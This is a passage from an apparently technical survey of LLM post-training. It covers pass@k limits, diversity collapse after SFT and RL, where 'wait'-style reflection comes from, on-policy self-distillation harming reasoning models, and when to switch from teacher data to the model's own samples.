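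Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested the ProRL models question by question, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each, depending on the benchmark. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. The trained model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175. Luck can decide which model solves a question that both rarely get right, but luck alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses.

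The details give each side some support. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, where ProRL's developers expected them, but so were 113 of the 175 losses. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% to the original model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to the original's 40% with 1,024. On a few other puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. Losses also outnumbered gains in the two 14-billion-parameter models, but each lost only 23 of nearly 3,000 questions.

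Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single dataset, once with SFT and once with DAPO. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% and the SFT model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model scored higher, at 66.9% compared with 55.2%.

Yao and colleagues propose that both accounts are right at different times. Early in training, the probability of a rare but better token hardly changes, because its update is proportional to that probability. Once the common token's probability is close to its maximum, occasional samples of the better token can start to raise its probability. This requires the rare token to earn more reward than the common one. In the example of listing and Fermat's theorem, longer training on ordinary problems would never bring the theorem back, but training on large-prime problems would.

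*BroRL* (2025), a follow-up to ProRL, attributes the loss partly to correct answers that training never samples. In its simulations, drawing many more traces per problem eliminated drops in the probability of correct answers. That is harder to achieve with a real model and long traces.

By 2026, much of the work had moved on to extending what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that problems on which every sample fails need some external structure before reinforcement learning can use them. One way to supply it is to show the policy part of a solution, as in POPE. *Flat-RLVR* (October 2026) still counts "forgotten" and "newly solved" problems over 256 samples to evaluate its method. The evidence suggests that standard training mainly sharpens what small open models can already do, with some real additions. None of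 these comparisons covered the much larger runs at leading laboratories, so they don't establish a limit for those runs.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking, training can never add a solution that the model could not have written before. It only changes how often the model writes that solution. After $n$ failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 1.2% for 256 attempts and 0.04% for 8,192. A rise from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in two would count as sharpening by the strict definition, but in practice the model has gained an ability.

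A model given many attempts can also succeed by guessing. With 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem, uniform guesses would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning traces for AIME problems with success rates below 5%. Excluding one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound trace for five of the six problems the starting model solved, and for four of the six the trained model solved. These results are reassuring, but the sample is very small. Lucky guesses are less likely to explain their programming results, because passing a full set of tests by luck is much harder.

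A model's average score can stay stable while the set of problems it solves changes. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, the two models each solved 12 questions but had only 10 in common.

The main limitation of pass@k for detecting narrowing is that it doesn't count methods. A policy that can solve a problem in ten ways gets the same full credit as one that can solve it in only one. In the mining loop of Qin and colleagues, the traces became less varied from round to round while accuracy with 50 attempts stayed stable.

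### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety directly. They took 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summarisation and creative writing. Their main measure was the average difference in meaning between responses, calculated from numerical representations of the text. The changes below are percentages of the pretrained model's variety:

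| Model line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when it learned to imitate two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Training on the model's own samples afterwards slightly increased variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the SFT loss to the narrow choice of teachers. The Instruct line supports this explanation, since it started from the Think model after SFT and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety when trained on responses from more sources. However, those responses also left out the reasoning, so the number of sources was not the only difference.

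RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive than it looks, because reinforcement learning may have preserved variety on these problems partly by changing the model so little. RL-Zero's six versions scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for the final Think model.

Some loss of variety is desirable, since a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct responses alone. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained. On the HumanEval programming test, less than 10% remained, so most of the variety lost there had come from wrong programs.

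The remaining variety has practical value. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off were both about 49% accurate. The RL-Zero model's correct responses were twice as varied, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before measuring anything, so a model that reached the same short answer by several routes would look uniform. This is a serious limitation for reasoning models. Their results are also consistent with the evidence that SFT can increase the number of problems a model solves, because a policy can learn from a teacher how to solve more problems and still end up with fewer ways to present each solution. Self-distillation can also narrow a policy, and Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information makes this worse.

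### What the remedies achieve

**Selecting varied traces** makes the output more varied without clearly helping the model solve more problems. When Qin and colleagues ran the plain loop, drawing 50 traces per problem instead of 10 made the trained model's output less varied. They then removed extreme outliers that might lower accuracy, selected varied traces from the rest, and reused traces from earlier rounds. With 50 samples on GSM8K, the variety in meaning among correct traces rose from 0.106 to 0.152, on a scale where zero means identical. Accuracy went from 71.8% to 72.2% with one attempt and from 97.5% to 97.2% with 50.

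In one test on MATH with 10 samples per round, keeping earlier data raised accuracy from 17.6% to 19.4% with one attempt and from 58.0% to 61.0% with 50 attempts, but variety barely changed. Reusing old samples also carries a risk of forgetting.

**Averaging weights** has stronger evidence behind it. Dang and colleagues averaged the parameters of an early and a late version of a model from the same SFT run. The early version had a higher pass@k and the late one a higher pass@1, and the averaged model matched or beat the better of the two on each measure. This is possible because pass@k depends on how success is spread across problems. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@2 of 75%, while a model with the same pass@1 that always solves one and never the other has a pass@2 of 50%. Raising the sampling temperature also spreads success more evenly, but it lowers average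 accuracy.

The averaged 2-billion-parameter model scored 5% to 7% higher on MATH when the team chose the best of many attempts, and it was a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Most of the experiments used models of 2 billion parameters or fewer. All of them averaged versions from SFT, so they don't show whether averaging can undo narrowing caused by reinforcement learning.

**KL penalties** have given mixed results. The Nvidia team found that a small penalty helped sustain entropy over a long training run. Yue and colleagues tested a penalty ten times larger, which left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Both teams used the reverse KL. A *mass-covering* penalty uses the forward KL, which does more to keep a method from disappearing. Karouzos and colleagues recommend trying it but did not test it.

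**Rewarding pass@k** directly changes which problems get attention. If $p$ is the policy's success rate on a problem, the gradient of $1-(1-p)^k$ is the ordinary gradient of $p$ multiplied by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

With $k = 8$, this factor is 7.5 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.06 at $p = 0.5$. Training therefore concentrates on problems the policy rarely solves and almost stops on the rest, so whatever variety remains in its solutions to those is largely preserved. But the factor is the same for every correct trace on a problem, so the objective gives no extra reward for a second method. The objective also needs at least one correct trace to learn from, which limited it in the POPE experiments.

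## Which reasoning habits does outside guidance add or remove?

Training with outside help changes how a model writes as well as what it can solve. SFT on a teacher's traces usually trains the model to write "wait" before rechecking a step. Self-distillation, in which a copy of the model is given the solution and grades the model's own traces, can weaken this habit.

### Where "wait" comes from

During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent, and many readers concluded that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reconsider. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited, Not Invented* by tracking "wait" through the training histories of open models. They sampled answers to MATH problems from 120 models and intermediate versions, and counted a model as using "wait" if the word appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

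| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only, from a model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning traces, from a model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already uses it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 models in the first row improved by a median of 42.9 points, so they did not need the word "wait" to get better at mathematics. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing it four times in 2.4 million tokens. The exception started from Qwen3-4B-Base, whose pretraining data may have included reasoning traces.

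Olmo 3's developers released the model at every stage of training, so we can see when the word appears. Its rate was 0.04 after pretraining and 4.03 after mid-training, which included reasoning traces in its data. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7. Reinforcement learning can therefore amplify a habit that it rarely starts, although this depends on the training recipe. The rate did not rise when Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO from the same model.

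### Does a copied habit do any work?

Kou and colleagues tested whether models write "wait" in response to errors. They gave models the opening of a solution, either with correct steps or with one arithmetic error added, and checked for the word in the next two sentences. The Olmo 3 base model, which had picked up "wait" from its training data, wrote it after 47% of the openings with an error and 20% of those without. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 74% and 25%. Reinforcement learning thus strengthened a link between "wait" and errors that the base model already had, but also produced a few more false alarms. The test doesn't show whether the model went on to fix the error.

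Another experiment tested a purely stylistic habit. The team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", which raised the word's rate to 7.5 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 GRPO updates, the word did not appear in 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter responses. But the word also disappeared when the team raised the limit. A model can evidently drop a word if it copied the word without the checking that normally follows.

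Earlier studies that Kou and colleagues cite also disagree. Some found that reflection after a first answer mostly confirms it, and that suppressing words like "wait" does little harm to models trained by reinforcement learning. Another found that such turns in the reasoning occur where the model's internal state indicates a change of belief. A model can check its work without using these words, so counting them gives only a rough measure of checking.

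### Why a teacher with the solution penalises hesitation

In OPSD, the grade on each token compares the model's log-probabilities with and without the solution $c$. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, point out that this is a standard quantity, the *pointwise mutual information* between the token and the solution:

$$u_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

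It is positive when seeing the solution makes the token more likely, and negative when it makes the token less likely.

Suppose the policy has listed the remainders of the powers of 7 and written "the cycle has length 12". Its next word is "So" with probability 0.8 or "Wait", followed by a recount, with probability 0.2. The solution shows that 12 is right, which makes a recount unnecessary, so the copy with the solution gives "So" a probability of 0.98 and "Wait" 0.02. The grade is $\log(0.98/0.8) = +0.20$ for "So" and $\log(0.02/0.2) = -2.30$ for "Wait".

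The recount may still help a policy that can't see the solution. If the policy succeeds 70% of the time after "So" and 90% after "Wait", an update that favoured tokens only for raising the chance of success would increase the probability of "Wait" from 20% to 24%, whereas self-distillation pushes it towards 2%.

Shen and colleagues found this pattern in the grades of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2025. Access to the solution made "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" much less likely, and words such as "Given" and "holds" more likely. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) shows a trace heading for a wrong answer in which a teacher with the solution gave "But" and "wait" grades of −1.96 and −4.97. In a trace that reached the right answer, one "but" received −12.70. These are selected examples, but they show that the teacher can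 penalise hesitation whether or not the trace needs correcting.

### What happens to the trained model

Kaur and colleagues applied OPSD to five reasoning models, which they call *thinking models*, and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. All five got worse. The largest change was from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%, and the smallest was from 61.2% to 60.4%.

They used the model with the largest drop, Qwen3-1.7B, to separate the effect of the solution from that of distillation:

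| Teacher | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, shown only the problem | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, shown the solution too | 35.0 |
| A copy of the student, shown the solution | 30.8 |

The larger teacher helped when it could not see the solution but did damage when it could. All the training traces stopped at 4,096 tokens, so short traces alone cannot explain the damage.

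The trained models matched or beat the originals when test answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They fell behind at limits of 32,000 and above, where the originals gained more from the extra room. Training had shortened the models' traces. Kaur and colleagues compared 7,200 pairs of traces, matched by model and problem, and found that verification words such as "check" fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens. Backtracking words fell only from 6.45 to 6.29, and hedging words from 3.79 to 3.62, so most of the drop in their number per trace came from the traces being shorter.

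According to the abstract, OPSD improves thinking models less reliably than it improves instruction-tuned models, which answer more directly. The accuracy figures support this only weakly. On an arithmetic puzzle, two instruction-tuned models each gained 0.6 points, while one thinking model lost 1.1 and the other gained 1.6. Qwen3-4B, which can work in either mode, provides clearer evidence. When tested in thinking mode, its score fell from 59.1% to 53.2% after training with thinking on, but was 59.0% after training with thinking off. Zhao and colleagues trained with thinking off when they introduced OPSD, which may explain their gains.

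Showing the teacher a full solution also changed its predictions more for thinking models. Kaur and colleagues counted *forks*, positions where even the teacher's most likely token has a probability below 25%. The solution cut the typical share of forks from 8.3% to 3.5% on a thinking model's traces, but left it near 6% on an instruction-tuned model's. They suggest that training removes the points at which a model could change course, but state that their evidence does not establish this as the cause of the lower accuracy.

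### Is the lost hesitation to blame?

Two later studies suggest that it is at most part of the cause. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, reproduced the damage in Qwen3-1.7B and then tried to undo it. They found that the model's hesitation words were concentrated at positions where it was most uncertain about the next token, so in one run they ignored the teacher's grades on the most uncertain half of tokens. The results on AIME 2025 were:

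| Training | Hesitation words per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3–10.6 | 38.1% |
| OPSD | 7.9 | 33.9% |
| OPSD without grades on uncertain tokens | 10.7 | 33.9% |
| OPSD with the student's thinking mode off | 11.1 | 42.2% |

Ignoring those grades restored the words but not the accuracy. Peng and colleagues argue that the uncertain positions are also where the model most needs correction, so the run lost useful grades along with harmful ones. That may be right, but the result also fits the view that the words did not determine accuracy.

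*Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite combination. OPSD lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 59.4% to 52.5%, but the rate of hesitation words barely changed, from 13.7 to 13.9 per 1,000 tokens. Instead, the model began to cite a solution it could not see, with phrases like "the example solution uses". The share of responses containing such a phrase rose from 13.6% to 66.7%. The starting figure is probably this high because the list of phrases also includes ordinary ones such as "the user said". The habit may depend on the wording of the prompt, which presented the solution to the teacher as an example response. Even so, justifying a step by citing an imaginary solution is a worse habit than not hesitating.

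### Demonstrations favour the common method

Some versions of self-distillation need no reference solution, because the teacher sees one of the policy's own correct traces. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compared this approach with GRPO on four sets of science questions. With Qwen3-8B, self-distillation had the higher pass@1 (73.4% to GRPO's 71.9%), but GRPO had the higher pass@16 (83.6% to 78.5%). These figures compare the two methods after training, although Robert and Qader present them as scores before and after self-distillation. Both gaps were wider with Olmo 3 7B Instruct, where self-distillation reached a pass@1 of 69.1% to GRPO's 62.0% and a pass@16 of 75.5% to GRPO's 84.0%.

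Common methods gain twice over in this setup. They supply most of the demonstrations, and a teacher that has just read a solution prefers traces that resemble it. Suppose 80% of the policy's correct traces list the remainders and 20% use Fermat's theorem, a ratio of 4:1. Suppose also that each demonstration makes the teacher favour its own method by a factor of four. Then 80% of demonstrations multiply the ratio by four and 20% divide it by four. The formula that Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive for the best policy under this objective averages these effects on a logarithmic scale, so, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the new ratio is

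$$4 \times 4^{\,0.8 - 0.2} \approx 9.2.$$

Ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would keep the ratio at 4:1.

The science questions are multiple-choice, which makes pass@16 a doubtful measure of variety. With four options, random guessing would succeed at least once in sixteen attempts 99% of the time, so the more consistent model can score lower just because it repeats its mistakes. A second experiment measured variety directly. Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path through a network in which each route ran through one category of things, such as birds or fruits, and the measure was how many categories it used across 64 attempts. The model used fewer categories after self-distillation than after GRPO, and the self-distilled version failed almost completely on a harder test that needed the less obvious routes.

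The students still used few categories, no matter how varied the demonstrations from other models were. The formula doesn't predict this, since balanced demonstrations should leave the ratio unchanged, so there must also be another cause. Token entropy, the usual measure of narrowing, didn't reveal the problem either. On the science questions, the self-distilled model had higher token entropy than the GRPO model despite its lower pass@16.

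### What to show the teacher

Several experiments vary what the teacher sees and keep the rest of the training fixed. *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026) compares four kinds of privileged information in self-distillation. Robert and Qader describe a test by Yu and colleagues in which a stronger model teaches a weaker one, scored on a set of exam questions. The two columns use different tests, so only the order within each is informative:

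| Shown to the teacher | Self-distillation | Stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | – | 63.0 |
| Final answer | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Hints for each step, not worked out | – | 71.3 |
| Reference solution | 20.8 | – |
| The policy's own correct trace, answer removed | 25.8 | – |
| The policy's own correct trace | 27.5 | – |

The final answer ranked last in both. In self-distillation, it barely changed the teacher's predictions for the reasoning, much as Li, Hong and Lan had found. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), even a worked solution to an unrelated problem did better than the correct answer. Some of the benefit of a worked solution may therefore come from seeing how a solution is laid out.

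The policy's own correct trace beat the reference solution by almost 7 points, and most of that lead remained after the answer was removed. This fits the evidence that a policy learns more from examples close to its own writing. But Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that this kind of demonstration narrows the policy, so a developer may be trading variety for accuracy.

A full solution is the riskiest form of guidance for thinking models. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, it produced larger gains than the bare answer when test answers were short, but did more harm when they were long. *PreSO* (2026) reports that the extra detail in full solutions can make training less stable than short hints do. A plan or hint leaves the teacher something to work out, so the teacher should have more reason to hesitate, though none of these comparisons measured this directly. Kara and Ersoy's critiques also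 worked better than the reference solution, but no experiment has compared the answer, solution, plan and critique under the same conditions.

### Correcting the teacher

Other fixes still give the teacher the solution but correct its grades. Chen and colleagues use *activation steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal state. Their vector for reconsidering is the model's average state before sentences that open with words like "wait", minus its average state before ordinary sentences. They find a vector for citing the solution in a similar way. While the teacher grades a trace, they add the first vector to its state and subtract the second. The student learns from the altered grades and needs no steering. Prompting the teacher to double-check its work and not mention the solution did worse than plain OPSD.

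Peng and colleagues' method, AD-OPSD, mixes the teacher's predictions with those of the original model, which has not seen the solution. It does so only at uncertain positions where the policy gives its chosen token more probability than the teacher does. In the example above, their formula gives the original model a weight of 0.61, so the target for "Wait" becomes

$$0.61 \times 0.20 + 0.39 \times 0.02 \approx 0.13$$

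instead of 0.02. These are the average accuracies for both methods, again on different sets of tests:

| Fix | Model | Before training | Plain OPSD | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Qwen3-4B | 59.4 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Steering | Qwen3-8B | 65.3 | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| Steering | Olmo 7B | 63.9 | 60.6 | 63.3 |
| AD-OPSD | Qwen3-1.7B | 49.8 | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| AD-OPSD | Qwen3-4B | 69.2 | 67.0 | 70.2 |
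| AD-OPSD | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 35.6 | 33.7 | 35.8 |

Both papers emphasise the gain over plain OPSD, which is up to 8.6 points. Compared with the model before training, the best gain is 2 points, and one model is slightly worse. The steering scores come from four attempts at each of 90 problems, too few to make gains of a point or two convincing. So far, these fixes mainly undo the harm that OPSD does to thinking models.

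AD-OPSD also restored only some of the hesitation. With it, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 8.6 hesitation words per 1,000 tokens on AIME 2025, well below its original rate, yet scored 40.6%, above its original 38.1%. A higher count is therefore a poor target in itself. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model to avoid flawed reasoning, reports a rise from 3.6 to 7.5 reflection words per response as a benefit, but the rise alone doesn't show that the extra checks caught any errors.

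Shen and colleagues go furthest by reversing the sign of the grades, so that training rewards the tokens an informed teacher would discourage. They add these grades to GRPO's usual reward, cap the bonus for hesitation, and switch the grades off when the teacher's predictions become too certain. Without that switch, training collapsed on two Qwen models. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 57.4% with GRPO alone, 30.6% with GRPO and ordinary self-distillation, and 65.7% with GRPO and reversed grades. Reversed grades still beat GRPO alone when the model had 32 attempts per problem, so the gain did not come from narrowing the range of solutions it produces.

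Part of that gain may come from recovering an ability the model already had. Qwen3-8B started at 25.5% on AIME 2024 in this experiment, whereas Kaur and colleagues measured 75.8% for the same model with thinking switched on. It probably started with thinking off, and rewarding hesitation may have helped it resume writing the long traces it was already capable of. Olmo 3 7B Think already wrote such traces, so it had less to recover, and it rose from 62.0% to 64.1% with GRPO and to 66.2% with reversed grades.

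## When should a training run switch from one source to the other?

Most training runs use both sources, so developers have to choose an order and a mixture. Experiments on chat and mathematics mostly favour outside data first and the policy's own samples later. The right moment to switch depends on how good the policy already is.

### Two rounds of DPO in four orders

Sun and colleagues gave three chat models two rounds of DPO, using either outside responses or the policy's own samples in each round. The outside responses came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers by many different models, and the preference model PairRM ranked both kinds. The scores are win rates against reference answers on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

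| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Outside | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Outside | Outside | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Outside | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | Outside | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 gained more from its own samples in both rounds. Zephyr did best with outside data followed by its own samples, and scored 11 points lower with the order reversed. Phi-2 always did slightly better with outside data, but its scores are so low and so close together that they are weak evidence.

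Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the policy rarely generates a good response, so pairs of its own responses mostly compare one poor response with another, and it learns more from varied outside responses. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it already generates good responses and gains more from high-quality pairs. On this account, Llama-3 began in the fine-tuning stage, Zephyr reached it after a round of training on outside data, and Phi-2 never reached it.

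A further experiment tested whether variety and quality were the cause by training Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. At the start, Zephyr's score rose by 5.4 points with Llama-3's responses, 5.6 with its own samples and 12.7 with UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, it rose by a further 8.6 points with Llama-3's responses, 12.5 with its own samples and 3.0 with more UltraFeedback. Llama-3 was still the better model on this benchmark, so quality can't be the whole explanation for the later result. Zephyr probably also benefited from the samples being its own.

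### A test for when to switch

The paper also proposes a way to find the boundary between the stages without training on both sources:

1. For each prompt, take two responses from the policy and two from the outside dataset.
2. Have the preference model compare each of the policy's responses with each outside response, which makes four comparisons.
3. Compute the share of comparisons that the policy wins across all prompts.
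4. Train on outside data if the share is below one half, and on the policy's own samples if it is above.

The reasoning starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$ that fits the preference model's judgements, so that the probability of $y_1$ beating $y_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big).$$

The better source is the one that ranks pairs of responses more like $\pi_G$ does. Sun and colleagues assume that each source assigns a higher probability to its own responses than to the other source's. Each source then always ranks its own response first, so its agreement with $\pi_G$ can be measured by counting how often $\pi_G$ also ranks that response first.

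At the start, the policy's share of wins was 62% for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. Zephyr's share rose to 66% after a round of training on outside data. In all four cases, the source that won more comparisons was also the one that worked better. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own samples, when it won 58% of comparisons but gained more from outside data (8.5 points against 5.5). Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of its samples, which won only 46% of the time in a length-controlled comparison. The test's reliability therefore depends on the judge used to compare the samples.

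The test is also in tension with the theory, since it measures quality, while according to the theory variety matters most at first. Following the test would presumably have meant starting with Llama-3's responses rather than Zephyr's own, yet the two worked equally well.

The effect of switching also depends on the loss function. With SLiC-HF, another method that trains on pairs, Llama-3's score fell from 28.9 to 12.7 when it switched from outside data to its own samples. The same switch under DPO took its score to 40.6.

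All these experiments measure chat quality, and the test doesn't carry over directly to mathematics. If the outside dataset contains only checked solutions and the judge is an answer checker, the policy can tie but never win, so a run that followed the test would never switch.

### Why new rounds beat a fixed dataset

Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas iterated DPO draws new responses in each round and has a judge rank them. Iterated DPO usually works better, but it changes both the responses and the source of the preferences. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) separated the effects of these two changes in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*.

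They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 4,700 dialogue prompts. A larger reward model supplied the original preference labels and also scored the results. For iterated DPO, they trained a separate preference model on the same labelled pairs and used it to judge new samples. In another version, the policy judged its own samples by how much DPO had raised each one's probability relative to the reference model. The win rates average comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the dataset's preferred responses:

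| Responses | Preferences used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Original labels | 63.3% |
| Fixed dataset | Original labels and the separate model's probabilities | 68.0% |
| New samples | Policy's own judgement | 66.8% |
| New samples | Separate model's choice of winner | 72.7% |
| New samples | Separate model's probabilities | 74.3% |

New samples alone raised the win rate by 3.5 points, and a better judge added another 5.9. But when both versions used the separate model's probabilities, new samples raised it by 6.3 points. The two changes reinforce each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

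The separate model seems to generalise from its training labels better than DPO does, although it can't contain more information than those labels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones, DPO memorised them almost perfectly while the separate model stayed at chance. The advantage depends on reasonably clean labels. With 45% of labels flipped, iterated DPO got worse every round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%, while offline DPO reached 37.6%.

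In mathematics, an answer checker is equally accurate on old and new samples, which makes the effect of new samples easier to isolate. Fresh samples added 3.2 points in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K loop, close to the 3.5 here, though the tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much.

### Teacher traces before reinforcement learning

Developers usually train reasoning models with SFT on a teacher's traces, then with reinforcement learning. They call the SFT stage a *cold start*, which DeepSeek-R1 popularised in January 2025. R1-Zero skipped this stage, and its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the developers therefore first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of long, readable traces. Olmo 3 Think follows the same order, with DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning.

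A cold start also raises the acceptance rate, so reinforcement learning has correct answers to learn from straight away. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on about 46,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces and then ran 500 updates of GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B, which has had little mathematical training, began GRPO with about 60% of its answers correct. Two methods that mixed in the same traces without a cold start never got the model above 30%. At an acceptance rate of 0.6, 98% of groups of eight samples contain both correct and incorrect answers.

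GRPO then raised Llama's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.9 to 43.7, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six benchmarks from 52.2 to 57.0. For Qwen, a run of only 50 updates with a higher learning rate achieved most of this gain, reaching 55.6.

A cold start can also harm the policy if the traces are few and unlike its own, as happened when Qu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on human solutions.

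### How long should the cold start last?

In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest equivalent of Sun and colleagues' experiment for reasoning models. They varied the length of the SFT stage by training Qwen2.5-7B on 889,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces and starting reinforcement learning from several points along the way. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each run to estimate where its score would level off.

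An early switch gave an estimated ceiling of 80.7. Switching after the loss on held-out traces had stopped falling gave 84.0, but took ten times as much SFT compute. These ceilings assume unlimited reinforcement learning, so they may overstate what a developer would get in practice. Within 200 updates, Llama-3.2-3B actually reached 65.5 with the best early switch and 70.4 with the best later one, a similar difference.

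Ding and colleagues recommend switching when the held-out loss is within 2% of its minimum. Some overfitting did little harm and occasionally helped. But on a dataset of easy problems, training until the held-out loss had risen by more than 10% sharply lowered the estimated ceiling.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, looked at why too much SFT hurts. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model either 2 or 32 passes through the same mathematical data, followed by the same GRPO training:

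| SFT | Token entropy before GRPO | Average score before GRPO | Average score after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 0.184 | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 0.024 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then repair | – | 5.4 | 17.5 |

After 32 passes, the model had almost memorised the data and was nearly certain of every token. Its samples therefore differed little, so GRPO had little to compare. Its gradients were larger than the 2-pass model's, but its weights moved less.

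The repair averages the overtrained weights with those of the pretrained model, then resets the few neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions. It almost halved the score before GRPO but led to the highest score afterwards, so accuracy at the end of SFT is a poor guide to when to switch. Thirty-two passes is a deliberately extreme setting. Overtraining did less damage in a test on tool use, where it lowered the final average from 53.8 to 52.5.

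Held-out loss is a better guide, but the best length of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still varies by task. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning helped little until the SFT loss had fallen to about 0.16, and then helped much more. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trains agents to navigate screens, the model that switched after one pass of SFT ended with a higher reward than those that switched after two to five.

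### Mixing both sources in one update

A developer can also avoid a fixed switch by putting outside traces into GRPO itself. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known method, LUFFY, in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. Each group of eight contains seven samples from the policy and one correct trace from DeepSeek-R1. LUFFY scores them together, using the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

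If all seven of the policy's samples fail on the remainder problem with the hundred-digit prime, the group's average reward is 0.125, so the teacher's trace gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If six of the seven succeed, the teacher's advantage falls to +0.125, and if all seven succeed, it is zero. Training therefore shifts from the teacher to the policy's own samples separately for each problem.

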